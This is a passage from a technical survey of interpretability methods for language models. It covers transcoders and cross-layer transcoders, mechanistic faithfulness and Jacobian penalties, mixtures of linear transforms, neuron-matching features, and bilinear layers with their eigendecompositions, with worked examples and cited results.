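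All five models predicted "a" well where it was correct, but only the 14-billion-parameter model correctly predicted "an" more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always chose "a". In the larger models' graphs, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features for writing "a" or "an".

To check this in the models themselves, Hanna and Ameisen set these planning features to zero on prompts a model had answered correctly, and "an" became less likely. On prompts a model had answered incorrectly, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. Neither change had much effect where the answer was "a". The effects were much weaker when all other features were held fixed, so the planning features must work partly through later features, as in the graphs.

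The models showed little sign of planning over longer distances. When completing rhyming couplets, they often identified the required rhyme in advance. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for that rhyme, the larger models often ended the line with the new sound. But the words leading up to it did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies these methods to Gemma 3 4B, which processes images as well as text. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders.

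### Errors, inactive features and size

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path that reaches it can't be traced any further back. On unusual text, error nodes can hide nearly all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, with the request written in scrambled capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had activated the features for refusal.

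The graphs also leave out inactive features, though keeping a feature off can be an essential step. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and facts suppress the features for declining to answer a question. To explain why Haiku makes up an answer, a researcher has to know why the declining features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, but that requires guessing what to look for.

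Larger transcoders have smaller errors, but they can split a concept into several features. No single feature was active on all twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. The researchers therefore group related features by hand, which takes time and probably loses information.

Large transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one H100 processor, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take 3,844 hours. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. Each feature in its transcoder would have one encoder vector and an average of about 13 decoder vectors, for a total of about 65 billion weights, roughly 25 times as many as Gemma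 2 2B itself.

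## Whether replacements compute what the MLP computes

A transcoder could predict an MLP layer's output perfectly on every training input and still compute it differently, just as two programs can sort the same lists correctly with different algorithms. An attribution graph built from the transcoder's features would then explain the transcoder but not the model. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a substitute computes its output in the same way as the original layer.

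### Accuracy and mechanism

Researchers also use "faithful" in weaker senses, to describe circuits that perform a task well and substitute layers with low output error. Both senses depend only on outputs, not on how the circuit or layer computes them.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, traces the problem to the move from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder only describes activations, so a poor choice of features can make the model's computation hard to follow but doesn't misrepresent it. A transcoder's features stand for steps in the computation. If those steps are wrong, the transcoder may match the layer on ordinary text but not on unusual text. Olah adds that a transcoder for a single layer has limited room to diverge, because it has only one nonlinear step to reproduce that layer's output.

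In most language models, nobody knows a layer's true units, so a transcoder's features can't be checked against them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories to allow this check. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 ReLU neurons but keeps only the 8 largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it has the same form as a transcoder with 8 active features. They then trained a transcoder with the same width and sparsity on the middle layer, so a perfect copy was possible.

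The transcoder's normalized squared error was only 0.01. Korznikov and colleagues also matched each neuron's output weights to the most similar decoder vector, and the average cosine similarity was 0.709. An autoencoder trained on the layer's output had an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465, while random vectors would have a similarity of about 0.24. The transcoder therefore recovered much of the layer's structure, but far less than its low error suggests. The average doesn't show whether the transcoder missed some neurons entirely or got most of them slightly wrong.

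### A layer that computes absolute values

Olah's example shows how a transcoder can go wrong. The layer to be replaced computes the absolute value of each input coordinate, using two ReLU neurons:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

Each input coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs, with a penalty on active features, learned almost exactly these neurons.

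Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated input was p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and the transcoder developed a feature that recognizes it and writes the correct answer:

p ReLU(λ p·x − b).

The original layer has no memorizing feature and treats p like any other input. It needs three active neurons for p, while the transcoder can use the memorizing feature alone, which lowers the sparsity penalty. In the trained transcoder, the ordinary features for the first three coordinates had also shifted so that they stayed off at p.

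Suppose λ = 2 and b = 5. These are the first three coordinates of the output for p and two nearby inputs:

| Input | True output | Output of the memorizing feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The feature gives exactly the right value at p but the wrong value when one coordinate changes. If the training data contain few inputs near p, this mistake will barely raise the average error.

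Olah found that memorization depended on the product of how often the input was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was. Transcoder training on real text can involve both repeated inputs and a strong penalty. A language model probably memorizes some passages too, so a transcoder feature for a famous quotation could be correct, but the feature alone doesn't show whether the model or only the transcoder memorized it.

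### Matching the Jacobian

The two mechanisms have different Jacobians at p. In the original layer, each output depends only on its own input, so the Jacobian for the first three coordinates is the identity matrix. For the memorizing feature, all nine entries equal λ, as if each output depended equally on all three inputs. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference,

|J_MLP − J_TC|²,

where J_TC is the transcoder's Jacobian and the bars denote the sum of squared entries. With λ = 2, the penalty for these nine entries is 27. No other value of λ can bring it below 2, because the feature's matrix has rank one and the identity matrix here has rank three.

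Computing the whole Jacobian would be expensive for a large layer. It is enough to compare how the layer and the transcoder respond to a small change in a random direction v, because

E|J_MLP v − J_TC v|² = |J_MLP − J_TC|²

if the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

The Jacobian is a reasonable stand-in for the mechanism of a single ReLU layer, where it is the sum of v_k w_kᵀ over the active neurons. Reordering the neurons does not change it, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights. Across many inputs, it also shows which neurons are active together. In Olah's experiment, the new penalty removed the memorizing feature, but the features for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted.

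Training could also satisfy the penalty without learning the right mechanism. A feature with very large weights and a very negative bias can have a large derivative while barely being active, so it adds little to a penalty on activation size. Olah reduced this problem with a penalty closer to a count of active features.

An exact match may not be desirable if the original layer uses superposition. Suppose a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons, each of which also helps represent other features. When the feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would reproduce these side effects. Korznikov and colleagues observed such mixing when they trained a dense MLP to imitate their sparse one and found that each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse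 neurons.

An imperfect Jacobian match could therefore mean either that the transcoder uses the wrong mechanism or that it omits side effects an explanation doesn't need. Olah presents these ideas as preliminary and low-confidence, and the experiment shows only that the penalty can work in a toy model.

### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

Cross-layer transcoders can diverge more from what the MLP computes, because a feature in one layer can write directly to the outputs of later layers. This can hide a step in the model's computation.

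Take a network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each equal to 1 or −1. The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

The second layer checks whether both pairs differ:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

A cross-layer transcoder can produce i without the second step. The first-layer feature ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) equals 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and 0 otherwise. Three similar features with different signs cover the other cases in which both pairs differ. If all four write to i, its value is correct for all 16 inputs and the second layer needs no features.

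Training rewards this shortcut. The objective penalizes active features, but it adds little penalty when an active feature writes to another layer, and none under a TopK rule. Another common penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. Under this penalty, a feature that writes equally long vectors to four layers is penalized only twice as much as one that writes to a single layer, while four separate features would be penalized four times as much. With a strong enough penalty, a cross-layer transcoder trained on this network activated no second-layer features, yet predicted both layers' outputs perfectly. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same network did find the second step.

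The four-feature shortcut also gives the right value of i when the inputs are any numbers between −1 and 1. The derivatives of i with respect to the inputs therefore match the network's, so comparing these Jacobians would not reveal the difference, but changing the intermediate values would. Setting e, f, g and h to zero before the second layer makes the network's i always 0, while the shortcut still gives 1 wherever both pairs differ. The two also give different outputs for some inputs outside the normal range. For a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the network gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0.

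The same problem seems to appear in language models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, more than three times as many features were active in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the positive influence on the top prediction came from the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder, but with ordinary transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers.

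The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes a software licence with the word "sell". The ordinary transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, and changing these features made the model predict "selling" instead. Changing them had a similar effect on an invented licence, so they weren't specific to the memorized text. The cross-layer transcoder had no apparent equivalent of these features, and its graph made the answer look like simple memorization.

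But nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so ordinary transcoders could be adding steps that the models don't take. Models also repeat information across layers, and cross-layer transcoders are used to merge those repetitions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski report a related pattern in two open-source cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the layer it read from, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 across the layers tested. This evidence, which they call preliminary, suggests that the connections to later layers don't copy individual neurons, but a feature could still be correct if it represents something several neurons compute together.

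### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Ordinary transcoders are also limited because the rank of their Jacobian can't exceed the number of active features. Each active feature s, with encoder vector e_s and decoder vector d_s, adds only the rank-one matrix d_s e_sᵀ to the Jacobian. Skip transcoders add a linear bypass to ease this limit.

In July 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, proposed a substitute with larger units:

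f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t·x − b_t) U_t V_t x.

Each unit t has a gate, φ(e_t·x − b_t), which is zero for most inputs, and a fixed matrix, U_t V_t. When the gate is nonzero, the unit applies its matrix to the stream vector instead of adding one fixed vector. The unit resembles an attention head, which also has a fixed matrix and a strength that depends on the input. If a researcher holds the gates fixed, path expansion can continue through U_t V_t.

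Their motivation was that transcoders split computations into too many small pieces, such as the "6 + 9" features for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the model represents numbers geometrically, a single linear transform might handle many sums at once.

The matrices in the mixture have low rank, because full-rank matrices for every unit would take too many parameters. The best arrangement Lindsey and colleagues found on Haiku used five ranks, from 512 down to 32. Each time the rank halves, the number of transforms doubles, so every rank accounts for about the same number of weights. The rank of the mixture's Jacobian can be as high as the sum of the ranks of the active transforms, so two active transforms with ranks 512 and 32 could give a rank of 544.

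Lindsey and colleagues trained mixtures and transcoders with the same numbers of parameters on Haiku's middle layer. Each increase in size doubled both the parameters and the training steps, which quadrupled the compute, and the largest transcoders had about 10 million features. For a given number of active units, the smallest mixtures had lower errors than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The transcoders improved little at the largest sizes, though the researchers say that poor tuning might explain this.

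Counting active units favours the mixtures, however, because a single transform of rank 512 has about as many weights as 512 transcoder features. The comparison matched total parameters, not those used on a given token. The result shows that mixtures are more efficient to train, but not that they explain a single prediction more simply.

The evidence on faithfulness comes from a different model, the 18-layer research model Anthropic had used for circuit tracing. Lindsey and colleagues compared the substitutes' Jacobians with the original layer's by cosine similarity, treating each matrix as one long vector. With the same number of active units, mixtures matched the original much better than transcoders did. Larger transcoders matched worse than smaller ones, while the mixtures were more stable. The mixtures' higher rank gives them an advantage on this test whether or not each transform corresponds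 to something in the model.

It is fairly easy to tell when a transform is active (one responds to full stops, for example, and another to Spanish text), but harder to interpret what it does. Lindsey and colleagues trained autoencoders on the stream before and after the layer and looked for the feature pairs that each transform connected most strongly, but the results were difficult to understand. Attribution graphs worked better, although some connections seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that carried a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and many of the results as incomplete.

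### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, had independently developed a similar design, the Mixture of Decoders. It computes

f(x) = Σ_n a_n W_n z, with z = σ(W_in x),

where only a few of the expert weights a_n are nonzero. The main difference is that the experts' matrices act on z, the activations of an ordinary dense hidden layer, instead of directly on x. The design learns its own W_in and has as many hidden neurons as the original MLP.

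To keep the number of parameters manageable, all experts share one matrix D:

W_n = diag(c_n) D.

Each expert only rescales the output coordinates of D by the entries of its own vector c_n. If none of those entries is zero, its matrix W_n has the same rank as D, so even a single active expert can have full rank. For GPT-2 small, sharing D across 21,490 experts reduces the number of weights from about 51 billion, with separate matrices, to about 19 million.

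Moving the shared matrix outside the sum gives

f(x) = (Σ_n a_n c_n) ⊙ Dz.

The substitute is therefore an ordinary MLP, Dz, and the active experts rescale its output coordinates. This makes the original layer easier to imitate, but it brings back the obstacle to path expansion, because every expert depends on the same dense nonlinear activations, z, which a researcher would still have to explain after understanding all the experts.

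Oldfield and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Llama 3.2 3B. It raised the models' loss less than transcoders or skip transcoders of about the same size at every number of active units they tried. In tests that used single units to detect topics or steer the model, experts did about as well as transcoder features. Oldfield and colleagues call the design faithful mainly because of its accuracy, which they regard as some evidence that it emulates the original layer. But the accuracy doesn't establish that the original layer divides its computation among units like these experts. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that their own low-rank transforms have narrower and more interpretable roles, but they have not compared the two designs thoroughly.

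### Transcoder features that match neurons

One can also check faithfulness by looking for the original layer's neurons among its transcoder's features. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder vector matches a neuron's effective input direction and its decoder vector matches the same neuron's output weights, both with a cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. Such matches are very unlikely to occur by chance. In Gemma 3 4B, a random vector would typically have a similarity of only about 0.08 to the closest of a layer's 20,480 signed neuron directions.

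Neuron features are a minority of most transcoders' features, but they are active more than ten times as often as other features on average. Their share of all activity in late layers depends on the threshold and on which layers one counts:

| Model | Share of features, threshold 0.6, one late layer | Share of activity, same layer | Share of activity, threshold 0.7, later half of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
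| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |

The late layer is two thirds of the way through each model. The Gemma figures are for the sparser of the available transcoders, and the Llama figures are for the narrower of two. By the stricter measure in the last column, the share ranges from 14% to 59% across all 13 transcoders and exceeds 50% in seven. Neuron features are less common in the early layers of most of the models.

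A neuron feature matches its neuron only approximately. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as the neuron it matched, so it responded to only some of the inputs that activate the neuron.

### Agreement between training runs

If a feature reflects something in the original layer, a second transcoder trained from a different random starting point should also find it. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In the narrowest pair, with about 32,000 features each, 9,800 features had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. Transcoders thirty times as wide, with about a million features each, had only 22,000 matches, and slightly under half of those were neuron features.

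The result was different for transcoders that use JumpReLU. In one with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred between runs, but only about 13,000 of those were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski have not explained the others. Repeatability therefore doesn't support a general claim that only neuron features are stable.

Disagreement between runs can also result from incomplete training. In the TopK transcoders, the encoder vectors of features that didn't match neurons stayed close to their random starting values, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions, 92% of features ended with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% from a random start, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Very different sets of features can evidently predict the layer about equally well, so the training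 objective alone doesn't identify the right set.

### Neurons and the Jacobian

Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured which features account for the agreement between a transcoder's Jacobian and the original MLP's. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave about the same score, and all the other features together gave about 0.05.

A transcoder can't score 1 on this test, because its Jacobian has limited rank. If the original Jacobian has singular values σ_1, σ_2, …, in descending order, the best possible score with k active features is

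√((σ_1² + … + σ_k²) / (σ_1² + σ_2² + …)).

Keeping only the k most active neurons, which requires no training, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders in late layers and came most of the way to this limit. The rank limit alone therefore doesn't explain the transcoders' low scores.

This is good evidence that the other features don't describe how the layer responds to small changes. It is weaker evidence that they are meaningless, since a feature could correctly describe larger changes, which Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test in this experiment. Olah's argument suggests that some of what the Jacobian contains may also be a side effect of superposition.

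### Predicting tokens and reconstructing the layer

Another replacement model keeps the MLP's k most active neurons and sets the rest to zero. Before any correction, the pruned neurons on Gemma 3 4B reconstructed the layer's output worse than its average would. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear map for each layer to correct the pruned output. With this correction, the replacement model's predictions were closer to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, than those of transcoders were, but it still reconstructed the layer's output much worse than transcoders did. Adding a linear bypass improved the reconstruction but not the predictions.

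Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture affects reconstruction error but not the model's behaviour. However, the comparison favours neurons, because training explicitly rewarded the correction for matching the model's predictions. A transcoder normally learns only to match the layer's output, and similar fine-tuning might improve its predictions too. The experiment does show that reconstructing the layer more accurately need not improve predictions. Neither measure tests whether the substitute uses the same mechanism as the layer.

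### Word pairs and the colour red

Transcoders did much better than neurons at detecting specific two-word phrases, such as "social security". For 75.6% of the 1,500 phrases tested in Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. None of the phrases appeared in the text that most strongly activated the best neuron.

The size of this advantage depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. On Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder reached 2.6%, while one trained to work at several widths at once reached 21.7%. The test also doesn't show that the model itself has a unit for each phrase, since a transcoder might detect a phrase because a dedicated feature makes the layer's output easier to predict.

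In a case study of Gemma 3 4B translating the Russian word for "red", a TopK transcoder separated meanings that the neurons mixed. Three relevant neurons were active in layer 22, but none was specific to red. One also responded to words about transparency, another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "Ted". The transcoder had features that responded specifically to "red". The decoder vector of one of these had a cosine similarity of 0.73 to the output weights of a single neuron and 0.85 to a combination of four. This supports the idea that some features outside the neuron basis represent real combinations of neurons. But in Google DeepMind's transcoder for the same model, the only features at this point in the graph matched single neurons, and one of them still mixed "red" and "transparent".

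### Removing features for addition

Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream. Subtracting the features' contributions from the original layer's output lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so they capture much of what the neurons contribute to the task.

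Of the 87 features, 63 closely matched neurons. Removing only those 63 lowered accuracy to 75.2%, while removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy by a further 45 points, so the 24 do carry part of the signal for addition. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artifacts of incomplete training, and they may not correspond to separate steps in the model.

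## Bilinear layers and polynomial approximations

A transcoder may compute an MLP layer's output differently from the layer itself. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the model with MLP layers that are easier to analyse, such as bilinear layers. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without an activation function, so each neuron multiplies two linear functions of the residual stream. The layer is nonlinear, but its weights can be combined into a quadratic formula that gives its exact output for every input. For existing models with ordinary MLP layers, researchers can try to convert those layers into bilinear ones or approximate them with polynomials.

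### A quadratic form for each output

Suppose neuron k has input weight vectors a_k and b_k and output weights v_k. Without biases, the layer computes

MLP(x) = Σ_k (a_k·x)(b_k·x) v_k.

To study one output, choose a direction c, such as the unembedding weights of a token. The layer's output along c is

c·MLP(x) = xᵀMx, with M = Σ_k (c·v_k) a_k b_kᵀ.

The expression xᵀMx is a quadratic form, the sum of M_ij x_i x_j over all pairs of input coordinates. Each output coordinate has its own matrix M, and together these matrices form a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional array that describes the whole layer and depends only on its weights.

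The entries M_ij and M_ji multiply the same product, x_i x_j, so only their sum matters. Replacing both with their average gives the symmetric matrix Q = ½(M + Mᵀ) without changing the output. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e_i of length 1 and real eigenvalues λ_i, so the output is a weighted sum of squares:

xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (e_i·x)².

Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons. The first neuron multiplies x₁ by x₁ + 4x₂, the second multiplies x₂ by itself, and both write to c with a weight of 1. The output is x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂², so the rows of Q are (1, 2) and (2, 1). Multiplying Q by (1, 1) gives (3, 3), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−1, 1). These two vectors are therefore eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 3 and −1. Scaled to length 1, they turn the output into

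(3/2)(x₁ + x₂)² − (1/2)(x₁ − x₂)².

| Input | Part from (1, 1) | Part from (1, −1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| −1, −1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The layer's output is large when the inputs agree and negative when they are opposite, which is hard to see from either neuron alone. Two neurons that squared x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ could compute the same function. A bilinear layer's neurons are therefore not a privileged basis, and researchers can describe the layer exactly using other directions.

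Because squaring a number removes its sign, this layer gives the same output for x and −x. Biases remove this restriction by adding linear and constant terms to the formula. They act as weights on an extra input that always equals 1, so the same algebra applies.

### Paths in pairs

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, extended path expansion to a one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP. With the attention patterns fixed, the MLP's input is a sum of contributions x_p, one for each path. The output along c is then

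xᵀQx = Σ_p Σ_q x_pᵀ Q x_q,

and every term involves either one path or two. With 12 heads and a direct path, there are 13 terms for single paths and 78 for pairs. A ReLU neuron with the same inputs can need 8,191 terms.

The weights alone determine how each pair interacts. For the direct path and head h, the table

W_Eᵀ Q W_O^h W_V^h W_E

has a row for each current token and a column for each token the head might attend to. An entry multiplied by twice the attention weight is what that combination adds to the output. The table applies to every text, but each output token needs its own. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the tables for one head have 125 trillion entries, compared with 2.5 billion for the head's direct effect on the logits. There is also still no natural way to divide a pair's contribution between its two paths.

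In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) read such interactions from a one-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. For one head, they looked for the pairs of earlier and current tokens that most strongly promote a quotation mark. In 99 of the top 100 pairs, the earlier token was a verb such as "say" or "whisper" and the current token was a comma or colon. They found this rule without running any text through the model, but they left out normalization to simplify the analysis.

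### Image classifiers

In their later work on bilinear MLPs, Pearce and colleagues applied the eigendecomposition to one-layer image classifiers for handwritten digits and clothing. They used each class's unembedding weights as c and displayed the eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the top stroke at different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors mostly respond to shapes that rule out a 5. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

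Another test trained a bilinear model on a known rule, which was to label an image "true" if it resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The decomposition produced one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the target picture. One squared term is enough for this rule because squaring gives the same result for a picture and its negative.

The eigenvectors were less clear in models trained without added noise, where they were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting. They then used the weights to construct masks that changed only these rarely used pixels and made the model misclassify digits.

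These results support the claim that the eigenvectors describe what the models compute. But handwritten digits are an easy test, and the unembedding directions already have known meanings. In a deep language model, most MLP layers write information for later layers, so a researcher first has to find meaningful output directions.

### A negation circuit

For language models, Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP's inputs and outputs. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they studied an output feature that promotes words such as "good" and "safe" after negations such as "not". Its largest interactions are between negation features and features that promote negative words such as "bad". Neither kind of feature interacts much with itself, so the output feature needs both kinds to be active, much as the imaginary "Golden Gate" neuron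 needs both words.

A product can be written as a difference of two squares, so a pure interaction between two features has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. Here, the two largest eigenvalues in magnitude were 0.62 and −0.66, close to this pattern. A single input feature activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancel, while both features together mainly activate the positive one. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.76 with the output feature's activation on inputs where it was active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example.

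They also tested more typical features in this model and in two larger ones with 162 and 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75, counting only inputs where the feature was active. But the result depended heavily on the autoencoder. In one layer, training it 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. So the simple structure depends partly on which directions are chosen for study.

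Q is exact and requires no data, but the autoencoder features used to interpret it are approximate and have to be learned from data. A single eigenvector can also mix meanings. In the one-layer story model, the leading positive eigenvector for "swim" responded both to phrases like "love to" and to text about putting on clothes, where "swim" could begin "swimsuit". Eigenvectors have to be perpendicular even if the model's concepts are not.

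### The cost of leaving out the activation function

Bilinear layers would be of little practical use if they made models much worse. In Shazeer's tests, they did better than GELU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues compared them with gated layers in six-layer models of about 30 million parameters:

| | Bilinear | Gated with ReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after equal amounts of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
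| Loss after equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% less data, but its advantage nearly disappeared at equal training time because the bilinear layer is faster to compute. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained models with 500 million parameters and replaced softmax attention as well. The modified model needed about 4% more data to match the standard one's loss. Allowing for flaws in the comparison, Riggs estimates that the modified model is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better. All these models are far smaller than current frontier models, so the performance difference at that scale is still unknown.

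*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes putting a modified quadratic function back into the gated layer when bilinear layers perform worse than SwiGLU. The aim is to match SwiGLU's performance while preserving the structure that makes bilinear weights interpretable.

### Converting a trained model

A SwiGLU layer can become bilinear through further training. Its gate function, SiLU, is Swish with β = 1. Lowering β to 0 makes the gate linear, leaving an elementwise product of two linear functions of the input.

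Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama-1.1B by gradually lowering β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of training, then trained it on another 280 million. The converted model's loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy that had the same extra training but kept its gates, which is about 5% higher perplexity. The gap was still shrinking. The conversion used about 0.01% as many tokens as TinyLlama's original training, which used 3 trillion. In a shorter experiment, setting β to 0 at the start led to the same final loss as lowering it gradually.

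The converted weights are exactly bilinear, but they belong to a different model. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model performs a task, even if the loss is similar. To explain the original TinyLlama, one would also have to show that the conversion preserved the circuit under study.

### Stacked layers

A bilinear layer can detect a pair of conditions by multiplying them. An exact detector for "Golden Gate Bridge" would have to multiply three, which takes two layers. The second layer multiplies outputs that are already quadratic, so it produces products of up to four inputs. With attention and normalization fixed, L layers give a polynomial of degree up to 2^L, or about 4.3 billion for 32 layers, the number in Llama 3.1 8B.

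The number of possible coefficients also grows quickly with depth. In a model of width 768, a quadratic polynomial for one output of a single layer has up to 296,065 coefficients. The maximum is about 15 billion for two layers and about 3 × 10^18 for three.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg decomposed a two-layer digit classifier by using each second-layer eigenvector as an output direction for the first layer. This creates a tree in which the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows as d^L, where d is the model's width and L is the number of layers. With two layers and a width of 300, each digit has up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors. Usually only one positive and one negative second-layer eigenvalue stood out, so the top of the tree was manageable. The researchers doubted that the method would scale to large models without improvements.

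In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoid expanding the tree. They use the weights of the entire network to calculate which directions at each connection between layers affect the final output, then discard the rest. In a three-layer classifier of photographed house numbers, they could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. Analysing the layers separately had suggested that 83 to 229 dimensions mattered at each connection, but analysing the whole network reduced this to 2 to 13.

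Much of this simplicity came from the first two layers being nearly linear. Terms involving the constant input made up about 90% of the size of their interaction matrices, and multiplying by a constant is linear. The last layer contained most of the real interactions between inputs. These interactions were essential to the task, since a purely linear classifier reached only 23% accuracy.

In Dooms and colleagues' results, their networks were slightly less accurate than ReLU networks at every depth, although the researchers describe the accuracy as equal. With one to four layers, their networks scored 83.8% to 86.5%, 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below the ReLU networks.

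### Making attention polynomial too

A transformer with bilinear MLPs still has two other nonlinear parts, softmax attention and normalization. Dooms and colleagues' classifier has no attention, and it normalizes by a single average that they can fold into the weights after training. Neither simplification works for a standard language model, so an exact expansion of its bilinear MLPs still depends on attention patterns and normalization divisors recorded from a particular input.

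*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) replaces each softmax pattern with the product of two sets of attention scores. An attention layer then becomes a polynomial of degree 5 in its inputs. Adding a bilinear MLP after it raises the degree to 10, and stacking two such blocks raises it to 100.

A tensor of that order is too large to write out, but some questions about it can be answered exactly using only the individual layers' weights. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the tensors of two entire networks by working through them one layer at a time. The similarity is 1 only when the networks compute the same function up to a positive factor.

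The tensor score was tested on a one-layer bilinear classifier trained to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The test measured how clearly several scores separated versions of the model saved before and after this training. Comparing outputs on normal images gave a separation of 0.09, while the tensor score gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but only someone who already knew about the diamond could make that comparison.

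They also applied the score to a two-layer transformer with polynomial attention, where it revealed distinct stages of training. The experiments show more convincingly that a network has changed than which parts are responsible. Comparing individual paths through a deep network, which would be closer to circuit analysis, is future work.

Ordinary transformers can also be described with tensors. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, which writes a whole transformer as one fourth-order tensor. That tensor depends on the input, like Golden's linear equivalents, so it lacks the main advantage of a bilinear layer. The survey lists only three substantive works on tensor methods for interpretability.

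### Approximating an ordinary layer

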